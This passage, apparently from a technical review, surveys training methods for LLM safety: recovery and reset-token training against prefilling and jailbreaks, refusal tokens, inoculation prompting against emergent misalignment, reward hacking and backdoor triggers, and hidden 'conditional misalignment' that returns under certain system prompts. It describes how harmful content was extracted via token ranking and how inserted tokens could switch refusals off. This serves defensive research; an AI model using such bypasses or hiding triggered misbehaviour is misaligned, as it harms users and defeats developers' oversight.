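The first term is essentially a recovery example, except that k can reach the end of the harmful response. The second term trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful response, after "Sure", after "Sure, here", and so on to the end. A harmful response of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop. This is partly a change to the loss, though a trainer could get a similar effect with 200 separate examples whose only target is "sorry".

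The researchers tested each term separately on Llama-3-70B, starting from the base model. The table gives attack success rates for two of the six attacks and the average across all six.

| Training | Request hidden in a coding task | Request posed as text to complete | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| With harmful beginnings | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
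| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the recovery format better than Qi and colleagues' main comparison, in which the original model had no extra fine-tuning. Training with harmful beginnings helped greatly when the request was posed as text to complete, but not when it was hidden in a coding task. In the coding task, the harmful part appears only after the model has written a good deal of ordinary code, and training at every position produced most of the improvement.

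The method raised the false refusal rate on XSTest to 64.0%, from 18.8% with ordinary refusals, perhaps partly because the loss repeats one stock word so many times. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured the drop in false refusals on the remaining XSTest examples, so it may not carry over to other kinds of harmless request.

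A model that refuses late could already have given useful instructions. The researchers checked for this by counting any harmful step as a failure, even if a refusal followed. In almost all cases, the model refused before giving any harmful steps.

### Discarding a bad start

Even when a model recovers, the user still sees the bad start. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when a response had become unsafe. Software then deletes everything up to and including the token, so the user sees only the new response. The model can still read the deleted text while it writes.

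The SFT target is a recovery example with one extra token:

log p(reset, r | x, h_≤k)

Zhang, Chi and colleagues chose k by trying random beginnings of the harmful response until a safety classifier flagged one as unsafe. They wanted the model to reset as soon as there was evidence of harm, but not before.

SFT on these targets barely improved safety. Across four sets of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 5.3% of the time after ordinary SFT and 4.8% after SFT with resets. The model trained with resets wrote the reset token in only 0.2% of its responses, so it had barely learned the behaviour. Qi and colleagues got recovery examples to work with SFT alone, but they started from a chat model that already refused well. Teaching a new token may also be harder than making a familiar phrase such as "I cannot" more likely.

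The larger gain came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, the preferred response started unsafely, reset and then answered safely, while the other was a full harmful response. In others, the preferred response was safe throughout, while the other started safely, reset and then turned harmful. After this stage, Llama used the reset token in 49.9% of its responses to the test requests, and its rate of unsafe responses fell to 1.5%. DPO without resets left the rate at 5.2%, so preference training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

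Resets also helped against prefilling attacks, which succeeded 2.6% of the time against Llama with resets, compared with 85.0% against the model without them. They were less effective against AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites jailbreak prompts and still succeeded 37.0% of the time. Resetting made users wait about a second longer for the first visible word on harmful requests, but the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

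Later versions delete less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset is wasteful when one toxic sentence appears in pages of acceptable text, and trains the model to go back to any point and replace only the faulty part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token naming the type of violation and another giving the distance to go back. The 2026 paper also reports that an instruction-tuned model trained on data made with the 2025 method scored much lower on a chat benchmark than a standard instruction-tuned model, so teaching selective deletion can damage general quality.

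### Limits of training on bad starts

Qi and colleagues' examples contain at most 100 tokens of harmful text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer harmful beginnings. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks. A version trained on recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. The training helped even when the harmful beginnings were longer than those in its examples, but the protection weakened as they got longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues searched only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed later or unusually worded refusals.

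Further fine-tuning quickly removed most of this protection. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Bach and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the original model gave harmful responses 21.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a recovery-trained version. The two results may be compatible, because Bach and colleagues seem to have tested plain requests without harmful beginnings. A model can still refuse at the start of a response after it has lost the ability to stop partway through.

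Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose a solution that does not change the training targets. Chat models read a few special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and in ordinary safety data the refusal comes immediately after them. Inserting these tokens again in the middle of a harmful response often makes the model refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens. With the start-of-turn tokens inserted, it refused over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier could also detect harmful responses from the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens, with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations. The models evidently had the information they needed to refuse, but their training had tied refusing to the start of a turn.

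Depth may not be the only problem, because Lyu and colleagues found that a short piece of harmful text can redirect a response even after a long stretch of refusal. Recovery examples with harmful text only at the beginning don't cover this case, so the researchers inserted harmful text at random points within refusals, chose the placement most likely to lead the model astray, and trained the model to return to refusing. This training made the model more robust to such interruptions and remained competitive with other defences against prefilling.

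*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, criticises the training objective itself. Suppose that after a bad start a model gives "First" a probability of 0.60, "Next" 0.30 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.01. Recovery training might raise "I" to 0.98 and lower "First" to 0.012 and "Next" to 0.006. "First" and "Next" would still be the second and third choices, but the loss on "I" would be only about 0.02, leaving little to learn. This is because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the others.

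With normal sampling, the model in this example would nearly always refuse. But someone who controls how tokens are selected can skip the refusal and take a harmful continuation ranked just below it. The researchers extracted harmful content from recovery-trained models this way. To counter this, they added a loss term that limits how much the model attends to the harmful beginning, which improved average scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful responses, by up to 4.7 times under this attack.

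This weakness mostly concerns open-weight models, because a company that runs its own model can keep control of token selection. People with the weights can also remove safety training by fine-tuning, and recovery examples do not prevent this, but exploiting the ranking takes no training.

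## Marker tokens and training-time instructions

A reset token marks the point where a response has gone wrong. Trainers can also put a marker at the start of a training example to label the kind of text that follows. If one label always comes before refusals and another always comes before answers, the model learns both behaviours and which label goes with each. It learns p(y | x, c), the probability of a response y given a request x and a label c, so whoever sets c later has some control over y.

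The model learns to write the label if it is part of the target, but only reads it if it is part of the input.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put one of two new tokens in front of every target y:

y′ = [refuse] + y  or  y′ = [respond] + y

The [refuse] token goes before refusals and [respond] before everything else. The model learns to predict which kind of response a request calls for, and then to write a response of that kind.

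When the model is in use, software reads the probability it gives to [refuse] as the first token. The response starts with [refuse] if

p([refuse] | x) > T

where T is a threshold between 0 and 1. Lowering T makes the model refuse more often. Without the token, a developer who wanted a different refusal rate would have to change the share of refusals in the training data and train again. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model declines to accept the premise and explains that H. G. Wells wrote it. With a high threshold, it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

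Jain and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on general chat data, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which pair helpful answers with requests that resemble those the model should refuse. The refusals covered requests that were unsafe or incomplete, had no definite answer, or treated the model as a person. The test set had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer. The F1 score in the table combines the share of requests the model refuses among those it should refuse with the share of its refusals that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

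| Training and threshold | F1 score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| [refuse] and [respond] | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| [refuse] and [respond], T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 22.8% |
| A refusal token for each of five categories | 0.935 | 11.6% |
| Five category tokens, T = 0.1 for two of them | 0.946 | 11.9% |

The tokens helped even without a threshold. Lowering the threshold for the single token made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, but it also raised false refusals by almost ten percentage points. With a separate token for each category, Jain and colleagues could lower the threshold for just the two categories the model handled worst. This raised the refusal rate for questions with no definite answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, with hardly any more false refusals.

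A fixed marker reduced false refusals here, which is a little surprising because a fixed opening made them more common in Kim and Kim's experiments. The contrast examples are probably the reason for the reduction. When Jain and colleagues left those examples out, the false refusal rate was 31.8% without the tokens and 32.9% with them.

A label does not guarantee the behaviour it names. The model refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases after [refuse], but it answered in only 277 of 323 cases after [respond] and refused in the rest. The labels also create a security risk, since a user who could insert [respond] might switch refusals off. A company can block that token in its own service.

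### Quality tags in pretraining

Researchers trained language models with labels of this kind before chat assistants existed. The labels, called control codes, were short pieces of text at the start of a document that indicated its style or subject. Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to alignment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), as did Maini, Goyal and colleagues in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

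Developers tag undesirable text instead of deleting it, so the model can still learn facts and language from it while associating its bad qualities with the tag. To get good text later, they can supply the tag for good text at the start or prevent the model from writing the tag for bad text. Someone has to sort the training data first, and the model learns any sorting mistakes as part of what the tags mean.

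### Asking for the bad trait

Sorting does not help much when the same target has both wanted and unwanted traits, such as working code with a security hole. In inoculation prompting, the trainer leaves the target unchanged but adds an instruction to the input telling the model to show the unwanted trait. The trainer removes the instruction after training, and the trait then appears less often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

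Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a toy case. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. A training example looked something like this:

| | Instruction | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (none) | I had ten eggs and ate four. How many are left? | QUEDAN SEIS HUEVOS. |
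| Inoculated training | You always speak in Spanish. | I had ten eggs and ate four. How many are left? | QUEDAN SEIS HUEVOS. |
| Intended result in use | (none) | What is the capital of Peru? | THE CAPITAL OF PERU IS LIMA. |

After ordinary training, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish, in capital letters. After inoculation against Spanish, it answered in English and still often used capitals, though less than before. After inoculation against capitals, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

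Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad outputs. They used three datasets, which covered insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three. However, the models kept the narrow habit and still wrote insecure code without the instruction. This may be because the instruction was about malice and didn't mention code.

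The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure coding examples that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure ones that did not. They added the same instruction to every example, telling the model to be evil only when the user's message had "an unusual token". This largely disabled the trigger, even though the instruction did not name it. The trainer also did not need to know which examples were poisoned.

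Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, concentrated on whether the model still learns the useful part of the data. They tried four kinds of task:

| Task | Unwanted trait in the data | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code that passes only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" |
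| Checking a user's maths | Agreeing with wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." |
| Persuasive replies on Reddit | Abuse | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

The training data for the coding task contained only cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the base version of Qwen2-7B still solved more problems properly than it had before training. Presumably it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions without learning to cheat. Results in the other tasks were also good on the whole, but small changes in a prompt's wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

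### Why it might work

The proposed explanation is based on the loss. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of a target a probability of 0.01. The loss on that word is about 4.6, so training would strongly increase the probability of Spanish. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the input, the probability might already be 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05, so training would change the model's default language less. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so their loss would stay high and the model would still learn to use them.

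If this is right, an instruction should work only if it makes the trait more likely, and several results fit. Tan and colleagues found that, with the insecure code, a prompt saying the model's code often had subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that did not mention errors didn't. In another experiment, they first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

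Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted trait before training, and compared this with how well the instruction inoculated the model against that trait. The correlation was 0.57 for both coding with Mixtral and the maths task, 0.69 for Reddit and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. A trainer can therefore test candidate instructions on the model before training and discard those that don't bring out the trait.

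However, how strongly an instruction brings out a behaviour before training doesn't perfectly predict how well it inoculates. None of the instructions made the base Qwen model cheat on coding problems before training, yet all of them beat the main alternative, which is to train as usual and add a safety instruction afterwards. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in a sample of responses, or the model may have learned to follow them early in training. Three of the maths instructions, by contrast, brought out a lot of agreement but inoculated poorly.

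The model may instead learn the trait but tie it to the instruction. Tan and colleagues also consider this explanation, because certain system prompts could still bring out misalignment in their inoculated models. The difference matters for safety because a trait tied to a cue, unlike one the model never learned, can return whenever something resembles the cue.

Both groups also found practical limits. The trainer has to know about the bad trait beforehand to describe it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

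### Use in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has applied inoculation to RL, where reward hacking is a practical problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

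The instruction was present both when the model wrote its outputs and when it was trained on them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the instruction afterwards, by editing the prompts of finished outputs and using the edited data for SFT. This did not prevent misalignment, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. So the instruction may have to influence how the model writes its outputs, as well as being present when it trains on them.

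### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues' main finding is that inoculation and other common remedies can hide bad behaviour. They call bad behaviour "conditional misalignment" if it stays hidden in ordinary tests and returns when the prompt resembles the training context. In their basic test, they ask a fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sample 100 answers to each. They then repeat the test with a cue from the training data.

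The effect does not require an inoculation prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison, gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code had a misalignment rate below 0.4% in the standard test, but 22.3% with a system prompt to write the answer as a Python string.

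Training on good data after the bad data was more effective. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time even with the Python cue, though this was still about ten times the rate without the cue.

To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues first repeated the experiment with insecure code and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, using eight copies of GPT-4.1. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code. Every inoculated example had come with a system prompt, so almost any system prompt may have served as a partial cue.

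The largest effect involved a persona. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In the same test without a system prompt, seven gave the name in at most 1% of responses.

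With the inoculation prompt restored, however, the rate was close to 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. (These later tests leave out one model on which inoculation had failed.) The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century, worked much better because the persona returned only with prompts very close to it. This variation makes it hard to predict which other prompts will bring back the trained behavior.

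The exact inoculation prompt brings a trait back, but this is less worrying because the prompt is written to elicit the trait and the developer can avoid using it. The stronger objection is that harmless and opposite prompts also bring the trait back, since users and businesses write system prompts that no developer can check beforehand. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that inoculated best were the strongest triggers afterwards. If that holds generally, choosing the most effective prompt makes the trait easier to trigger later.

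These experiments used SFT, while Anthropic's result came from RL, so Dubiński and colleagues tested two features of RL separately. The first was training on the model's own outputs. They had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. When they repeated the experiment on other models, the method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

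The other feature was reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 18.4% under the inoculation prompt after training on wrong answers from a model that did not reason first. When the other model did reason, and the targets included its reasoning, the rate fell to 3.1%. That model's reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have worked like a longer inoculation prompt. But the rate was only 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the targets, leaving empty tags. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the tags themselves had some effect. The cause is unclear, though, because these answers were also generated differently from those in the 18.4% case.

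Together, these results help explain Anthropic's success, but they don't show that its models are free of hidden triggers, which standard questions alone would not reveal.

### Stratified inoculation

One weakness of plain inoculation is that the model never sees an example of good behaviour without the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation. It needs a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The trainer

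- puts the inoculation prompt on every example not known to be clean;
- gives the clean examples many different prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements such as a fact about honey, and instructions to do the opposite of the unwanted trait;
- repeats the clean examples so that they make up more of the training.

In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data and were repeated to fill 25% of the training positions. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, on prompts that did not ask for it. The last column is for a model trained only on clean examples, which required 20 times as many.

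| Unwanted trait | Plain inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and undue agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Emergent misalignment was also lower than with plain inoculation. It fell from 28.5% to 12.6% for the model trained on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for extreme sports, and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The desired trait was stronger on average, although the financial model used less of the technical vocabulary it was supposed to learn.

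Some of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples. To separate this from the effect of the prompts, Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on them. This did better than plain inoculation and worse than the stratified version, so the prompts also made a difference. Varying the prompts mattered most for capital letters. Without any repetition, the score was 31.4 with the inoculation prompt on everything, 28.9 with one neutral prompt on the clean examples and 9.8 with varied prompts. For poetic style, plain inoculation did better than both alternatives.

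A trainer with some clean data could also discard everything else and train on the clean examples repeatedly. This suppressed the unwanted traits better than stratified inoculation did, but the model learned less of the wanted ones, evidently because the discarded mixed examples were still useful for training. In the financial case, 287 of 600 responses were too garbled to score.

In practice, a classifier or a person has to identify the clean examples. In experiments, treating bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. A trainer should therefore treat an example as clean only if it is very likely to be. The mistakes in these experiments were random, but a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad examples.

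Stratified inoculation leaves the trait available to anyone who asks for it. In the capital-letters case, the original inoculation prompt still produced a score of 90.6. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore added a clause to the inoculation prompt saying that it applied only when a certain password was present, and gave some clean examples the same prompt with a wrong password. The trait then appeared much more with the right password than with any of the wrong or altered ones they tried. A company could delete the password from users' requests before the model reads them, much as it could block [respond].

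### Inoculating with an invented word

Unlike the words in ordinary instructions, an invented word would not appear in everyday prompts, and a developer could stop the model from writing it. But Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string does not inoculate, so the model has to learn what the word means before it is trained on the bad data.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model the meaning of a marker token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, and trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In the documents, AI systems behave badly in quarantine mode and well everywhere else, and a researcher's note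 may explain why. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

Without the token in the prompt, the model gave misaligned responses to 21% of questions like those in training, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no midtraining. On six broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. Training on documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the benefit does not depend on learning that the mode is for bad behaviour.

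The boundary was not secure, however. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant in X mode", using ordinary English words for X and never the special token:

| Cue in the system prompt | Questions like those in training | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "quarantine" | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| "simulation" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "sandbox" | 0.38 | 0.27 |

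With the word "quarantine", the model was about as misaligned on risky advice as a model without the midtraining. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 or 0.02, so the words alone did not cause the misalignment. It is unclear whether the model responded to the words' meaning or to the phrase "in X mode", which resembles the training prompts. Testing an unrelated word, as in "holiday mode", would help distinguish these explanations.

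The method was also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because so many examples of bad behaviour outweighed the statement that such behaviour belonged to one mode. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

When RL rewarded only dangerous advice, the best version of midtraining kept misalignment low in every run and was more consistent than ordinary inoculation prompting. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. In that setting, adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions brought back some of the midtrained model's misalignment. After SFT, ordinary inoculation prompting led to less risky advice than midtraining and did about as well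 on the broader tests, with no midtraining.

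## Placing the explanation before or after the answer

A label at the start of a target can influence everything the model writes after it. A rationale can influence the answer in the same way if it comes first, but a trainer can also put it after the answer.

### Two ways to split a target

Let x be the request, r the rationale and a the answer. The probability of a target that contains both can be split in two ways:

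Rationale first: p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Answer first: p(a, r | x) = p(a | x) × p(r | x, a)

The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so each factor becomes a separate term in the loss. With the rationale first, the model learns to write a rationale from the request, then to produce the answer from the request and the rationale together. In use, the model has to write its own rationale, so its chance of giving answer a is

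p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the rationales it might write. A good rationale can supply intermediate results that the answer needs, and a bad one can lead the model to a wrong answer.

When the answer comes before the explanation, it depends only on the request, and software can stop the model as soon as it has answered. In tests by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, stopping there made small models at least 50 times faster.

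Chen, Zhou and colleagues also point out that a rationale usually reveals the answer. A model trained on rationales followed by answers can therefore learn to take the answer from the rationale and largely ignore the question. The loss on the answer is then close to zero, and the model learns to choose between answers mainly from the few words in the rationale that favour one of them.

### How a later explanation can improve the answer

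Training on an explanation can improve the answer before it, since the same weights produce both. The clearest evidence comes from Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, who put the answer first and masked its loss, so that the models learned only from the explanation:

L = −Σ log p(r_i | x, a, r_<i)

Training improved direct answers in 91% of the 90 combinations of ten open models and nine benchmarks. An instruction to answer and then justify the answer helped in 83% of them without any training. The effect of training is therefore more fairly measured against the instruction alone, which it beat in 73% of cases.

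Chen, Zhou and colleagues propose that putting the explanation after the answer also focuses training on hard questions. They argue that a model that would have answered wrongly will predict an explanation of its wrong answer, so the correct explanation produces a large loss. In their training runs, the loss was higher on questions the model got wrong, and the gap grew only when the answer came first. However, the model reads the correct answer before it predicts each explanation, so it is unclear why it would still predict an argument for a different answer.

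### When the answer needs intermediate steps

Reasoning first has a clear advantage when the answer depends on intermediate results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Sin and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 solved 46.7% when it answered immediately and 47.7% when told to justify its answer afterwards. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, an older and much smaller model, solved 95.4% by reasoning first. The two tests had different settings, but these could hardly explain a gap of almost 50 points.

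A very small model may not reason well enough to benefit from giving the rationale before the answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, which have under a billion parameters each, on 12 reasoning tasks, and putting the answer first worked better on most of them. On questions about dates, GPT-2 scored 67.6% with the answer first and 36.0% with the rationale first, though on GSM8K it did slightly better with the rationale first (7.0% versus 6.6%). They then added a component that chose the order for each question, and this version matched or beat both fixed orders on all 12 tasks.

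### Cases where answering first worked better

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace trained three small models on multiple-choice commonsense questions. A larger model wrote a rationale for each question after seeing the correct answer. Putting the answer before the rationale gave higher accuracy than putting it after, for every model on every dataset. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B, including a test in which the researchers shuffled the tokens of each rationale.

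| Target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.5% | 58.2% | 73.4% |
| Rationale, then answer | 70.6% | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.6% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 25.8% | 35.2% | 20.5% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.1% | 67.3% | 76.5% |

The comparison provides little evidence about step-by-step reasoning. In the paper's main example, the rationale begins "The answer is B because", so the model would choose an answer before giving any reason even when the rationale comes first.

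In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. When the rationale came first, the trained model tended to pick the last option. With the answer first, training on 900 examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 38.3%, compared with 36.3% for the same examples without rationales. Replacing the rationales with unrelated text reduced accuracy to 28.0%, lower than before training. The main results cover only the answer-first order, so it is unclear how much accuracy the other order loses.

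In the largest of these comparisons, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a person's health record whether they would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random person who is later diagnosed than to a random person who is not. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

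Over 504 combinations of target format, training settings and sampling settings, models trained on the label alone averaged 0.734. Those trained to write a rationale first averaged 0.604, or 0.592 when the rationale was divided into steps. Even the best of the rationale-first runs (0.698) was below the median label-only run (0.755). Su and colleagues then moved the label in front of the same rationales:

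| Model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The rationales seem to have been sound. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy and use of the record. Adding five worked examples with rationales to an untrained model's prompt raised the average score from 0.563 to 0.648. The small share of the loss that falls on the label can't explain the problem either, because the label-first targets contained the same text and did well.

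### Rationales written with the answer known

Su and colleagues blame a mismatch between how the rationales were written and how the model has to use them. The model that wrote them was given both the record x and the correct label y, so each rationale R(x, y) selects facts that fit a known label. When the rationale comes first, the trained model has to write it without the label and then base its prediction on what it wrote. When the label comes first, the model predicts from the record and explains afterwards, the same order in which the training rationales were made.

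The errors fit this account. Many people who never develop dementia have high blood pressure or smoke, so a rationale can mention these facts truthfully without distinguishing the people who will develop dementia from those who won't. The best rationale-first model wrongly predicted dementia for 86 people in the test set, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. The rationale-first model gave too much weight to signs of general ill health, such as a duodenal ulcer.

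But Su and colleagues did not try rationales written without the label, so they can't separate the effect of knowing the outcome from the effect of writing any rationale first. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems twice, once from the problem alone and once after being shown the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only solutions with correct answers, then trained a copy of the model on each set. The reasoning came before the answer in both sets.

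| Test | Answer hidden from the writer | Answer shown to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition maths) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Solutions written with the answer hidden were longer, but cutting them to the length of the others left accuracy on MATH-500 at 95.0%. The instruction caused most of the loss in accuracy. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the writer to derive it first, the trained model scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral prompts it scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

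Reasoning written with the answer already known often states that answer early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of these solutions, compared with 26.6% of solutions written with the answer hidden. The model trained on solutions written with the answer known also tended to state answers early, even though it wasn't shown the answers in the test. It failed to finish 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the copy trained on the other solutions, as one might expect of a model that had seen few examples of searching for an unknown answer.

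This partly supports the disease-prediction account. Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, and predicting a yes-or-no diagnosis is arguably closer to answering those than to working through a maths derivation. But Lee and colleagues had trained their models only on maths, while Su and colleagues trained and tested on the same task.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Before fine-tuning, the model's F1 score on contradictions was 79.2% when it gave its reason first and 52.1% when it answered first. The researchers then fine-tuned it on both orders, using rationales written by a model that had seen the correct label. Afterwards it scored slightly higher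 when it answered first (88.4% against 87.4%), and the same was true for the other two labels. Training on such rationales may have removed the benefit of reasoning first, but general practice at the task could also explain the change.

### Reasons after a safety verdict

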